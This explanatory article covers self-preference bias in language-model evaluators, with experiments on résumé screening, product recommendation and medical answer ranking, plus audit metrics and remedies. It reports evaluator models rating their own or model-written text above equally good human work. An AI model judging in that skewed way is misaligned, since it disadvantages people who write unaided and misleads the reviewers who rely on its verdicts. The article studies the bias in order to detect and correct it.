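# Human oversight of AI evaluators that favour their own output

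## What self-preference is and where human reviewers sit

Organisations use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to judge text as well as produce it. An *evaluator model* is a language model used to score, rank or choose between pieces of work or candidates. Much of what it judges came from a language model, sometimes the same one. Experiments have found that some evaluator models favour their own output over equally good work by others, which researchers call self-preference. A common safeguard against errors in automated judgement is to have a person review the verdicts. How much that person can do about self-preference depends on what causes it and which verdicts they see.

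An evaluator model works from a prompt, which contains written instructions, the criteria and the material to judge. In hiring, an employer might supply a job advertisement and a batch of résumés and ask for a ranking. Scoring suits paper review. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues had ten models fill in a review form for research proposals, with marks from 1 to 10 for novelty, feasibility, expected effectiveness, excitement and overall merit. Recommendation usually involves a choice between two options. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues asked models to choose between two descriptions of the same product or paper, one written by a person and the other by a model. Another format is the rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria that the model ticks off, which Pombal, Rei and Martins use in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based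 Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). When a model chooses between "A" and "B", researchers can often read the probability it assigns to each, so they can measure how strongly it leans as well as which way.

### Three preferences that look alike

*Self-preference*, defined strictly, is an evaluator model's tendency to favour its own output over work of equal quality from a person or another model. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) uses "self" to mean only that the same underlying model wrote and judged the text, and does not claim that the model has any notion of itself. The paper defines *self-recognition* separately, as a model's ability to tell its own text from text written by others. A model could in principle have either without the other.

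Self-preference is difficult to measure mostly because the answers compared must be "of equal quality", and a model that writes well ought to rate its own work highly. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers with the names hidden. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the eight judges together also ranked Opus first in 69.3% of their verdicts. Compared with where the other seven judges put the same answers, Opus moved its own up by about one position. Qwen 3.8 27B, a much weaker model, beat its competitors in only 18.8% of its own comparisons and still placed its answers a third of a position higher than the others did. A model's win rate in its own rankings is therefore not enough to tell whether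 it favours itself. The physicians' review was unfinished, so the outside standard here is other models, which may share tastes that a doctor would not.

A model may also favour model-written text in general. In Laurito and colleagues' experiment, every model tested chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time. The same five models had written the descriptions and chosen between them, so Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, could test whether each had an additional preference for its own. Żatuchin, who is also affiliated with the firm Rankfor.AI, analysed 21,828 of the choices, adjusting for how attractive each writer's text was to all choosers and how strongly each chooser favoured model text overall. The remaining preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95%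 interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The data could probably have revealed a preference of about 3.4 points or more, but cannot show whether a smaller one exists.

These two preferences harm different people. If an evaluator favours model-written text in general, applicants who write unaided are at a disadvantage whichever model the employer uses. If it favours its own output, applicants who happened to use the employer's model gain over those who used a competitor's, and neither group is likely to know it. Ansari and colleagues found an own-model effect in all eight of their judges, while Żatuchin detected none, but the tasks (long medical answers and short descriptions, respectively) and the generations of model differ too much for either result to refute the other. It seems safest to treat self-preference as varying with the model and the task, so a deployer, meaning the organisation that uses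 the evaluator model to make decisions, cannot assume that it is present or absent.

### Recognition and predictability

Panickssery and colleagues proposed that a model favours its own text, even when nobody has told it which text that is, because it recognises it. They used news summaries written by people and by three models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2. For the same pairs of summaries, they asked each model which one was better and which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own with 73.5% accuracy. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using examples from 500 articles, which raised the accuracy of both above 90%. They also trained other copies on unrelated tasks, such as comparing vowel counts. Across all these versions, self-preference increased roughly linearly with self-recognition.

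Panickssery and colleagues also checked whether the causation might run backwards, with models claiming summaries as their own because they were better. It apparently did not, since the evaluators showed no general preference for summaries from the retrained copies. Even so, the researchers say their experiments support a causal link without fully establishing it. They had no independent ratings to control for summary quality. The models' preferences also often changed with the order of the summaries. Llama 2 reversed its preference in 89% of pairs when the two summaries were swapped, and GPT-3.5 did so in 58%, so the results rest more on averaged probabilities than on firm choices.

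Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offered a different explanation, based on perplexity. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict, calculated from the probability the model assigns to each successive word or word fragment. Wataoka and colleagues used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people had voted between two chatbots' answers. When voters preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 also chose it 94.5% of the time; when they preferred the other answer, GPT-4 chose that one only 42.5% of the time. In one conversation, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave one, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see physical objects. Both replies were good, but the person preferred the plain list and GPT-4 preferred its own reply.

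Wataoka and colleagues could calculate perplexity for six open models. Four of the six rewarded predictable text more strongly than the human voters did, and in those four it made little difference whether the model had written the text itself. If this explanation is right, self-preference is a by-product of favouring predictable text, because a model's own writing is nearly always predictable to it. However, the explanation could not be tested on GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias, because its perplexity values were unavailable.

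Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and later results count against any simple version of either account. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, asked ten newer models whether they had written a given text. Average accuracy was 82.1% on short texts and 72.3% on longer ones. A model that always said "no" would have scored 90%. When asked to pick the author from a list of ten, the models did about as well as chance. If self-preference depended on a model being able to report that it wrote a text, it should be rare.

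But a model can respond differently to its own text without being able to say that the text is its own. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that each of five models made narrower, more confident predictions for the next word when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The effect was almost absent in the smallest models tested and grew with size. G. and Lindsey traced part of it to an internal signal of how surprising the latest word was, which links this implicit recognition to predictability. Models used a different internal mechanism when they explicitly reported that someone else had written part of their reply.

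Changing the text itself has also had mixed results. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) replaced two words in the evaluator's own answer with synonyms. The evaluator then recognised its answer less often and was less likely to favour it when it was wrong. But when the evaluator paraphrased the competing answer to put both in its own style, self-preference rose again. With style evened out, the model apparently chose the answer whose content it agreed with, and rewording doesn't remove that preference.

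*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges only on answers they had not written. Each judge compared answers from two model families, and in half of the comparisons one answer came from another model in the judge's own family, such as a Llama of a different size. Support for a family's answers was 6.7 percentage points higher when the judge came from that family. Controlling for how predictable each text was to the judge reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, but the remaining effect was still statistically significant. Pombal and colleagues' results favour recognition as the explanation. On coding tasks, when nine open models recognised failed work as their own, they were 1.88 times as likely to pass it as other models' failed work, compared with 0.72 times when they did not recognise it. The gap was much smaller on a test of following instructions. Sorting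 the same judgements by perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a model, produced no consistent pattern.

Labels saying who produced an output can also affect how models judge it. Chae and colleagues removed writing style as a factor by having models select 20 story elements from a fixed pool of 200 and then judge one another's selections. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and excluding two judges that barely distinguished between them, they found no self-preference when the selections were unlabelled. Yet the label "your own selection", compared with "another language model", raised scores by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had made the selection. In Ansari and colleagues' medical rankings, by contrast, naming the model behind every answer slightly weakened self-preference. These labels used model names rather than "your own", and a model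 told that "GPT-5.6 Sol" wrote something may not treat that as a statement about itself, though neither experiment tests this.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of what earlier studies measured was ordinary uncertainty on hard questions. Where a real preference remains, predictability, recognition and agreement probably all contribute, to degrees that vary by model. For oversight, the more useful finding is that the cues are in the text itself, so an employer who removes every mention of ChatGPT from the résumés leaves most of those cues in place.

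### Where the reviewer stands

A *human reviewer* is the person who sees an evaluator model's verdict and can accept, change or reject it before it takes effect. Organisations can place reviewers at quite different points in the process, which determines what evidence they have.

Someone who approves each decision sees, at least nominally, every candidate along with the model's verdict. They have the fullest view but are also the most exposed to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendation. A recruiter who reviews only the shortlist has fewer files to read and can read them properly. But if self-preference pushed a good applicant down to sixtieth place and the shortlist stops at twenty, the recruiter never sees that applicant's résumé, and the twenty on the shortlist may all look suitable.

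An appeals handler fits the definition only loosely, since the verdict has usually gone out already. Appeals bring rejected cases back for review, but they depend on applicants suspecting a problem, and a rejected applicant has little reason to suspect that the résumé's wording suited a different model. Checking a sample that includes rejections avoids this problem. The checker has time to compare accepted and rejected work, perhaps without seeing the model's verdict first, but most decisions are never examined.

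In any of these positions, the reviewer's job has three parts, and a reviewer can succeed at one without succeeding at the others. The first is *noticing* that a verdict is skewed, for example that one candidate should not have ranked below another. The second is *identifying* the cause. Self-preference is one possibility, but evaluator models have other biases that can skew verdicts in the same way. In Ansari and colleagues' data, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, and in Awuni and colleagues' experiment, 55.4% of paired verdicts changed when the two answers swapped positions. When a reviewer sees a polished, lengthy, model-written application beat a plain one, the cause may be self-preference, length or position, or the application may simply be better.

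*Correcting* a single case is easy because the reviewer can overrule the model. Correcting the cases that nobody noticed, which the same tendency also affected, is much harder. Someone has to review past verdicts or change the evaluator, and changing the evaluator is often up to the vendor that sells the screening product. The right correction also depends on the cause. Shuffling the order of candidates helps with position effects but does nothing about self-preference.

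A single rejection seldom proves bias by race or sex either, but auditors can look for those biases by sorting applicants into groups. With records of applicants' sex, for example, they can compare the rates at which men and women pass the screen. A similar check for self-preference would need an *authorship record*, which shows whether a person or a model wrote each text, and which model. Employers rarely have one. Applicants don't usually say whether they used a model, many will have mixed their own sentences with a chatbot's, and Bai and colleagues' results suggest that asking a model to name the author would yield little better than guesses.

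Without that record, the reviewer has only individual verdicts, each of which looks reasonable. The average shift in Ansari and colleagues' rankings was 1.22 positions in a list of eight. A sensible person might also rank an answer third when other judges would rank it fourth, so the skew shows only when someone compares hundreds of such rankings by the author of each answer.

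## Experiments on models that screen résumés and recommend options

Employers seldom have a record of who or what wrote a résumé, which they would need to detect self-preference in a screening model. Researchers can create this record by having a model rewrite part of a résumé that a person wrote. The two versions form a *matched pair*, which describes the same candidate and differs only in who or what wrote the text. If both versions are equally good, a screening model that doesn't favour either author should pick each about half the time. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, ran this test on 2,245 résumés.

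### The résumé experiment

The résumés came from LiveCareer, a résumé-building site, and predate the wide use of language models, so people most likely wrote them. They cover 24 occupational categories, including teachers, chefs and engineers. Xu and colleagues changed only the executive summary, the short paragraph in which applicants describe themselves, and left employment history, education and skills as they were. For each résumé, they deleted the person's summary, gave the rest to a model and asked for a new summary of 30 to 80 words, roughly the range of the middle half of the human ones. Nine models wrote summaries: three from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4-turbo), three sizes of Meta's Llama, and one each from Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek.

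The researchers then told each model that it was a résumé screener, showed it two summaries labelled A and B, and asked which candidate's résumé was stronger. The model could answer only with a letter, and it saw neither the rest of the résumé nor a job description. One summary was always its own, and the other was either the person's original or another model's version. The researchers randomised the order so that any preference for the first position would even out over the whole set.

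This design holds the candidate constant, but the two summaries can contain different information. In one example that Xu and colleagues print, the person's summary mentions a friendly attitude and a talent for solving network issues. GPT-4o's summary mentions fluency in English and Twi, a bachelor's degree, and jobs as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook, all of which it took from elsewhere in the résumé. An evaluator that sees only these two summaries could reasonably choose GPT-4o's for its content, regardless of who wrote it.

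### Two measures of preference

Xu and colleagues borrowed two measures from research on discrimination by algorithms. The *statistical parity gap* is the plain difference between how often the evaluator chooses its own text and how often it chooses the alternative:

P(chosen | own text) − P(chosen | other text)

Every comparison has exactly one winner, so a model that picks its own text with probability p picks the other with probability 1 − p. The gap between the two probabilities is 2p − 1, which is zero for an even split. If the model chooses its own summary in 75 of 100 pairs, the gap is 50 percentage points.

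A model that simply writes better summaries would also show a gap on this measure. The *equal opportunity gap* tries to remove that advantage by looking at each text only in the pairs where it deserved to win:

P(chosen | own text, and own text is better) − P(chosen | other text, and other text is better)

To calculate the equal opportunity gap, researchers need a *reference judgement*, an outside verdict on which item is better. Suppose human judges compare 100 pairs of summaries and prefer the evaluator's in 60 and a person's in 40. The evaluator picks its own summary in 57 of the 60 pairs where the judges preferred it (95%), and the person's summary in 10 of the other 40 (25%). The equal opportunity gap is 70 points. The statistical parity gap for the same choices is 74 points, because the evaluator picks its own summary 87 times and the person's 13 times. An evaluator that agreed with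 the judges on every pair would still have a parity gap of 20 points, but its equal opportunity gap would be zero.

Xu and colleagues estimated the equal opportunity gap mainly by regression. They modelled each choice as depending on who wrote the summary and on measurable features of the text, such as length, tone, grammar and overlap with the rest of the résumé. The coefficient on authorship, β, converts to a gap through the formula (e^β − 1)/(e^β + 1). For GPT-4o, β was 2.305, which means odds of about 10 to 1 in favour of its own summary when the measured features are equal, or a gap of 82 points. The method's weakness is that these features are only proxies for quality. They capture whether one summary is longer or more formal, but barely capture whether it makes a more convincing case, so β also includes the effect of any difference in how convincing the summaries are.

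The researchers also recruited 18 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to supply reference judgements directly. Three people judged each of six kinds of comparison, and each person judged 30 pairs.

### Own text against a person's

Before any adjustment, eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries over the human ones, by 26 to 98 points. After the regression adjustment, the gap for the larger models ranged from 67 points (GPT-4-turbo) to 82 (GPT-4o). It was 28 points for Mistral's small model and about 12 for the middle-sized Llama, while the smallest Llama showed no preference.

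The range of 67% to 82% measures gaps in percentage points, but it is easy to misread as a share of choices. A gap of 82 points means that the model picks its own version about 91% of the time, and a gap of 67 points means about 83%. The press release *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026) calls these figures "self-preference rates", which most readers would take to mean 67 to 82 choices in every hundred. The phrase comes from Xu and colleagues, who gave "self-preference rates" of 68% to 92% in the abstract of an October 2025 conference version. The full paper describes the unadjusted gaps as models being "between 26% and 98% more likely" to choose their own résumé, but a model with a gap of 98 points chooses its own résumé 99 times for each time it chooses the person's.

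The human judgements support the same conclusion. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 each consistently picked their own summary, even in pairs where the annotators had preferred the human-written one. This is harder to explain away than the regression because it doesn't depend on a list of text features. However, the annotators had a link to the full résumé and chose the summary that represented it more effectively, whereas the models had to name the stronger candidate from the summaries alone. A model could therefore pick the more impressive summary, and an annotator the more faithful one, without any bias about authorship.

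A bigger problem with calling this self-preference is that no evaluator had to choose between a person's summary and one by a *different* model. GPT-4o's 91% could reflect a preference for its own writing, or a preference for model-written text in general that would have benefited DeepSeek's summary just as much. The experiment also had no evaluator quality baseline, a control that compares how often a model chooses its own inferior answer with how often it chooses another model's equally inferior one.

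### Own text against another model's

The comparisons between models are a better test because models wrote both texts. Their results are much weaker and conflict with each other. The table shows the gaps Xu and colleagues found, in percentage points. A negative gap means the evaluator preferred its competitor's summaries. The adjusted figures are calculated from the paper's regression coefficients.

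| Evaluator | Competing writer | Unadjusted | Adjusted | Adjusted, polished text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | 28 | 12 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 | 69 | 16 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | −39 | −18 | −21 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | 45 | 5 (not significant) | −25 |
| Llama 3.3 | GPT-4o | 2 | −3 (not significant) | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-V3 | −7 | 2 (not significant) | 6 |

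DeepSeek-V3 is the only one of the three models with a consistent preference for its own summaries, and even that is doubtful. Before adjustment, it favoured its own text over GPT-4o's by 28 points, but GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's text over its own by 39, so the simplest explanation is that DeepSeek's summaries do well with both models. Averaged over all six pairings, the adjusted gap for the original summaries is about 2 points, equivalent to a model choosing its own text 51% of the time. That average hides real preferences in both directions, so the choice of writing tool can still make a difference. But it suggests that "use the employer's model" is poor advice for applicants, and an applicant to a firm that screened with GPT-4o would have done better with DeepSeek.

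There are too few human judgements here to settle much. Measured against the annotators' verdicts, Llama 3.3 favoured its own text over GPT-4o's by 13 points, but the 95% interval runs from −22 to 47, so the true preference could be strongly for its own text or fairly strongly for GPT-4o's. None of the other estimates comparing models was statistically significant either.

### When the model only polishes

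Many applicants write a summary themselves and ask a chatbot to improve it. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with summaries revised this way, telling each model to make the text clearer without adding or removing any skill, role or achievement. This also solves most of the information problem, because the model no longer has the whole résumé to draw on.

The models' preference for their own versions over the human text shrank but did not disappear. GPT-4o's adjusted gap fell from 82 points to about 49, so it chose its own polished version about 74% of the time. Qwen's gap fell by a similar amount, from 78 to 47. The declines were smaller for Llama 3.3 (79 to 69) and DeepSeek-V3 (72 to 64). Part of the original effect likely came from the extra facts that models had included in their summaries, at least for GPT-4o and Qwen. The rest probably comes from wording, although the polished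 paragraphs may also simply be better. The models did not always follow the instructions. In one printed example, the smallest Llama credited a customer service worker with "driving business growth", which the person had not claimed.

Polishing also changed which model's writing the evaluators preferred (last column of the table). Llama 3.3 had shown no detectable preference between its own summaries and GPT-4o's, but it favoured its own polished text over GPT-4o's by 33 points. GPT-4o came to prefer Llama's polished text to its own. The candidates and evaluators were the same in both versions of the experiment, so an auditor who measured one writing task could not assume the result held for another.

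### From pairs to shortlists

Employers compare different people, not two versions of one person, so Xu and colleagues simulated a more realistic screening round for each of the 24 occupational categories. They drew five candidates and included each twice, once with the human summary and once with the evaluator's own. The evaluator then picked and ranked four of these ten entries for interview. The researchers ran this 30 times per category with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3. An evaluator with no preference should give each kind of summary two of the four places on average.

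Candidates whose summaries the evaluator had written were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture and automobiles. The 95% interval excluded zero in every occupation.

The paper gives no separate formula for these percentages. As an ordinary ratio, "60% more likely" would mean that model-written summaries took about 2.5 of the four places and human-written ones 1.5. But the paper also uses "more likely" for gaps in percentage points, and a 60-point gap would mean a split of about 3.2 to 0.8. Either way, the preference is weaker than in the head-to-head pairs, presumably because the evaluator also had to weigh real differences between five people. A recruiter who received one such shortlist would have little reason to question it, since a split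 of three to one or two to two is unremarkable.

The simulated applicant pool is also unusual because half of the applicants used the employer's model and the other half used none. Real applicants use many models, and some edit the output. If most applicants used a model, fewer people would face the disadvantage of a human-written résumé, and the outcome for everyone else would depend on preferences between models, which are inconsistent. The 23% to 60% figure therefore applies when people who write unaided compete with people who use the employer's model. It doesn't measure the disadvantage of using a different model.

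### Two remedies

Xu and colleagues tested two ways of reducing a model's preference for its own text over a person's. The first added an instruction to the prompt, telling the evaluator not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI wrote the résumés. The second took a majority vote among the evaluator and the two smallest Llama models, which had little or no preference for their own text. The adjusted gaps, in percentage points, were as follows.

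| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82 | 79 | 72 |
| Instruction to ignore authorship | 61 | 30 | 60 |
| Majority vote with two small models | 30 | 23 | 29 |

Telling a model to disregard authorship takes almost no effort, and it removed more than half of the gap for Llama 3.3 but much less for the other two models. GPT-4o still chose its own summary about 80% of the time. If the preference comes from how fluent or complete a paragraph looks, rather than from a judgement about who wrote it, the model may be following the instruction and still choosing the same text.

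The majority vote looks far more effective, but much of its effect could come from adding random votes. If the two extra models voted at random, an evaluator that picked its own text with probability p would be part of a panel that picked that text with probability 0.25 + 0.5p, which halves the gap. Random votes would therefore reduce GPT-4o's gap from 82 points to 41, and the real panel reduced it to 30. The smallest Llama's votes were close to random, with almost no relation to authorship or to any of the measured text features. Random votes dilute good judgement as much as bias, and Xu and colleagues do not report whether the panel still chose the better summary. An employer could replace the small Llamas with capable models from other developers, but the capable models in this experiment all strongly preferred their own text to the human text. If that reflects a shared preference for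 model-written text, such a panel would probably put human-written résumés at a disadvantage too.

### Newer models and products on sale

All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with models released in 2026. Ansari and colleagues' medical rankings show that recent models can still favour their own answers, but long clinical answers are very different from 50-word career summaries. It is unknown whether current models would show a gap of 80 points or 20.

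The closest thing to a more recent test is an investigation of two recruitment products, Manatal and Talenteria, by the campaign group Privacy International in January and February 2026. *Humanless Resources?* reports that both products scored CVs from ChatGPT higher than CVs written by people, even though the ChatGPT versions left out the names of the candidate's employers and universities, which a recruiter would normally want to know.

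Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes how two staff members applied for a legal and a technical post using their real work histories. Each had a basic CV of their own and one that ChatGPT produced from a list of their previous jobs and the full text of the job advertisement. Including the advertisement makes the result hard to interpret, because a CV built from the employer's own wording should do well with any system that looks for matching terms, even a simple keyword filter. To test for self-preference, the group would have needed a CV from a different model given the same advertisement, and ideally a human-written one tailored to it as well.

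Talenteria (2026) gave much the same explanation in its reply. The company denied intentionally favouring AI-written CVs and said that a CV tailored to the job description may appear more suitable because it contains more matching terms. It also disclosed that its product used GPT-4-generation OpenAI models during the test and had since moved to the GPT-5 family. OpenAI models were therefore assessing text from an OpenAI chatbot, so self-preference could have arisen, but this test cannot show whether it did. Some customers can also choose among OpenAI's models, so two employers using the product may have different evaluators.

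Privacy International also found that Talenteria gave identical CVs different scores, which complicates any audit. The group had set the product to reject candidates who scored below 6 out of 10 and to send those between 6 and 9 to interview, and the scores varied enough to move the same CV from one outcome to the other. With that much noise, a reviewer who compared one human-written CV with one from ChatGPT could not tell whether a difference in scores reflected a preference or chance. Talenteria acknowledged some variability and said that human recruiters also differ. Since the test, it has let recruiters override the match score.

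### Signals that survive rewriting

*Automating inequality?*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) on 16 November 2026, examined the effect of gender when AI both writes and screens a résumé. According to a news summary, Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six language models generated 35,280 résumés across 98 occupations, with the candidate's gender assigned at random in the prompt. The design separated gender's effect on the writing from its effect on the later assessment.

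The researchers then removed direct references to gender and tested whether a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, could still identify the intended gender. It was right 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing if men and women were equally common. The models had evidently described men and women differently in other ways too. A screening model could use those differences, though this test does not show that it does. Employers who try to make review blind by deleting names and pronouns from model-written résumés may therefore leave much of the information about gender in the text.

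On average, the models scored men and women almost the same, because they penalised women in occupations where women are a minority and men where men are, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, discussed the results in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of expert reactions. The differences were small, at around 2.7% of the score in the most segregated occupations. But in jobs where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a female candidate was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screen. Carrasco Farré concluded that auditors should check each occupation separately, because a system could look fair on average and still be unfair in every individual job. Averages can also hide self-preference, since Xu and colleagues' gaps between models ranged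 from −18 to 16 points but averaged about 2.

Instructions were a poor remedy here too. According to Carrasco Farré, asking the models to be neutral did almost nothing, while asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, many times the original difference. Giving the writing model more specific details of education and experience was more promising, according to Bot Mutiny's summary. This reduced some of the differences in the generated text, though not all of the differences in assessment. The experiment used English-language résumés, took the US labour market as its reference, and did not follow any real applicants.

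### Recommending products, papers and films

A recommendation model makes the same kind of choice as a résumé screener, but often nobody reviews it. A shopper who asks an assistant for one suggestion doesn't see the alternatives. The main experiment is in *AI-AI Bias*, which Laurito and colleagues released in 2024 and published in PNAS in 2025. Models chose between descriptions of products, papers and films. They strongly preferred GPT-4's product descriptions. Those descriptions might simply have been better, so the researchers also asked people to choose without telling them who had written what.

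People did not share the models' preference for model-written product descriptions. In the first round of this comparison, they chose the model-written description only 28% of the time when GPT-4 had written it and 29% when GPT-3.5 had. For abstracts of scientific papers, they chose GPT-4's version 60% of the time and GPT-3.5's 46%. Laurito and colleagues called this baseline preliminary, and it includes fewer than a thousand choices. Even so, it suggests that the disagreement between models and people depends heavily on what is being described. Many human readers share the preference for GPT-4's abstracts, so a person checking those choices would often agree with the model. With product descriptions, the model tends to favour the text that a buyer would like less.

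Żatuchin detected no extra preference for a model's own text in these choices, which fits the weak and inconsistent differences between models in the résumé experiment. If that pattern holds in real shops, a seller who writes product descriptions by hand would lose sales to competitors who use almost any chatbot, and using the same model as the shop would add little benefit.

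## Tests that separate self-preference from sound judgement and from error

An evaluator model can have a high *win rate*, choosing its own text in most comparisons, simply because it writes well. In Chae and colleagues' experiment with story elements, for example, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections above the others' by the widest margin of any judge. But nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's selections among the best, so its high ratings were probably justified. Later studies have controlled for quality, and then for error, and an audit of a résumé screener could do the same.

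### Subtracting an outside verdict

One way to allow for quality is to compare the evaluator with a reference judgement. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had pairs of models answer the same requests, asked each model which answer was better, and put the same pairs to three models that had written neither answer (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). They call their measure the DBG score, for the difference between the biased judge and the "gold" one:

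DBG score = evaluator's win rate for its own answers − reference judges' win rate for those answers

The DBG score is based on a simple model of choice. Let δ be the true difference in quality between the evaluator's answer and its competitor's, and b the evaluator's bias towards its own. An S-shaped function σ turns these into a probability, so the evaluator chooses its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), whereas an unbiased judge would choose it with probability σ(δ). If δ is 1, an unbiased judge chooses the evaluator's answer 73% of the time. A bias of 0.5 raises this to 82%, for a DBG score of 9 points. The same bias adds only 2 points when δ is 3, because the better answer would nearly always win anyway. DBG scores are therefore comparable only between contests that are about equally close.

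Subtracting the reference judges' preference rate can change a result, as it does for Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen preferred its own answers to Llama 3.1 70B's in 52.3% of pairs, while the reference judges preferred Qwen's in 54.5%, so Qwen underrated its own answers by about 2 percentage points. Llama, judging the same pairs, preferred Qwen's answers in 50.0%, so comparing only the two models would have suggested that Qwen had a slight self-preference.

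Chen, Wang and colleagues also tested Qwen models of different sizes against the same Llama model. The smallest, with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), had a DBG score of 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. The researchers concluded that larger models are less biased and make better judges.

The method depends on the reference judges being right. When people judged 100 of the pairs, they agreed with the reference models on only 74, but the disagreements mostly cancelled out, so the overall win rates were within 3 points of each other. An error of 3 points matters little for a score of 42, but it is larger than the bigger models' scores.

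Reference models may also share preferences that people lack. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), models and people rated the same samples of model behaviour. The models' ratings of verbosity correlated much more strongly with text length (0.87) than people's did (0.44). Adding more judges or swapping the order of the answers cannot remove a bias that all the judges share. This is a serious problem in hiring, where a screener that favours model-written text will look unbiased if the reference models favour it too.

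Ansari and colleagues needed no separate panel for their medical rankings, since every model judged every answer. They compared both the ranks and the scores that judges gave each answer, and the two measures sometimes disagreed. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale of 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. This can happen because a judge that scores everything low can still rank its own answers first. An auditor who looked only at scores would have concluded that Terra was biased against itself, although ranking determines which answers make a shortlist.

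### Using answers that can be checked

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, avoided the need for anyone's opinion by using maths problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, where a program can check the answer. Eleven evaluators compared their own answers with those of the same seven competitors. The researchers then looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct and calculated two rates:

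Legitimate self-preference = pairs where the evaluator chose its own correct answer ÷ all pairs where it chose its own answer

Harmful self-preference = pairs where the evaluator chose its own wrong answer ÷ all pairs where its own answer was wrong

On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B had a legitimate rate of 97% and a harmful rate of 86%. Both can be high because the first is a share of the cases where the model chose its own answer, and the second is a share of the cases where its own answer was wrong. Suppose a model's own answer is right in 95 of 100 pairs and wrong in 5, and it chooses its own answer in 93 of the 95 and 4 of the 5. Its legitimate rate is then 93 out of 97 (96%), and its harmful rate is 4 out of 5 (80%). A strong model is seldom wrong, but it may still choose its own answer in most of the cases where it is.

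Chen, Wei and colleagues found that, across the maths and multiple-choice tests, models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges but tended to have higher harmful rates. The 86% for Qwen is an average over its seven competitors. The rate was 100% against five of them but only about 50% against GPT-4o and Mistral Small. All of these rates are based on the few problems that Qwen got wrong.

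An auditor can check whether a résumé summary's claims match the applicant's employment history. But résumés have no answer key, so the auditor still needs a reference judgement of which summary makes the better case for an interview.

Tests of a remedy also need to separate justified from unjustified choices, because a remedy that removes bias can also reverse correct judgements. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried to reduce self-preference in Llama 3.1 8B by adjusting its internal activity as it compared news summaries. They took their reference judgements from three other models and checked 283 of these by hand. One version of the adjustment reversed 97% of the choices in which Llama had wrongly preferred its own summary, but also 87% of those in which it had been right to prefer it.

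### When the evaluator is guessing

Even when an answer key shows that a model often chooses its own wrong answers over correct ones, the cause may not be self-preference. A model that gets a maths problem wrong may also be unable to recognise the correct answer. If it guesses between the two, it will choose its own answer half the time, but it would choose anyone else's wrong answer just as often.

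Roytburg and colleagues designed the *evaluator quality baseline* to separate these two cases. It works as follows:

1. Find questions where the evaluator's answer was wrong, or worse, and an opponent's was right, or better.
2. Show the evaluator both answers, in both orders, and record the average probability that it votes for its own.
3. Find another model whose answer to the same question also lost to that opponent. Put this answer in place of the evaluator's and ask again.
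4. Subtract the second probability from the first, and average the differences over all the questions.

As a formula:

Excess self-preference = P(vote for own losing answer) − P(vote for another model's losing answer)

The opponent's answer and the difficulty of the question are the same in both comparisons. If the evaluator is only guessing, the two probabilities should be about equal and the excess close to zero. When several other models also failed a question, Roytburg and colleagues averaged over all of those models.

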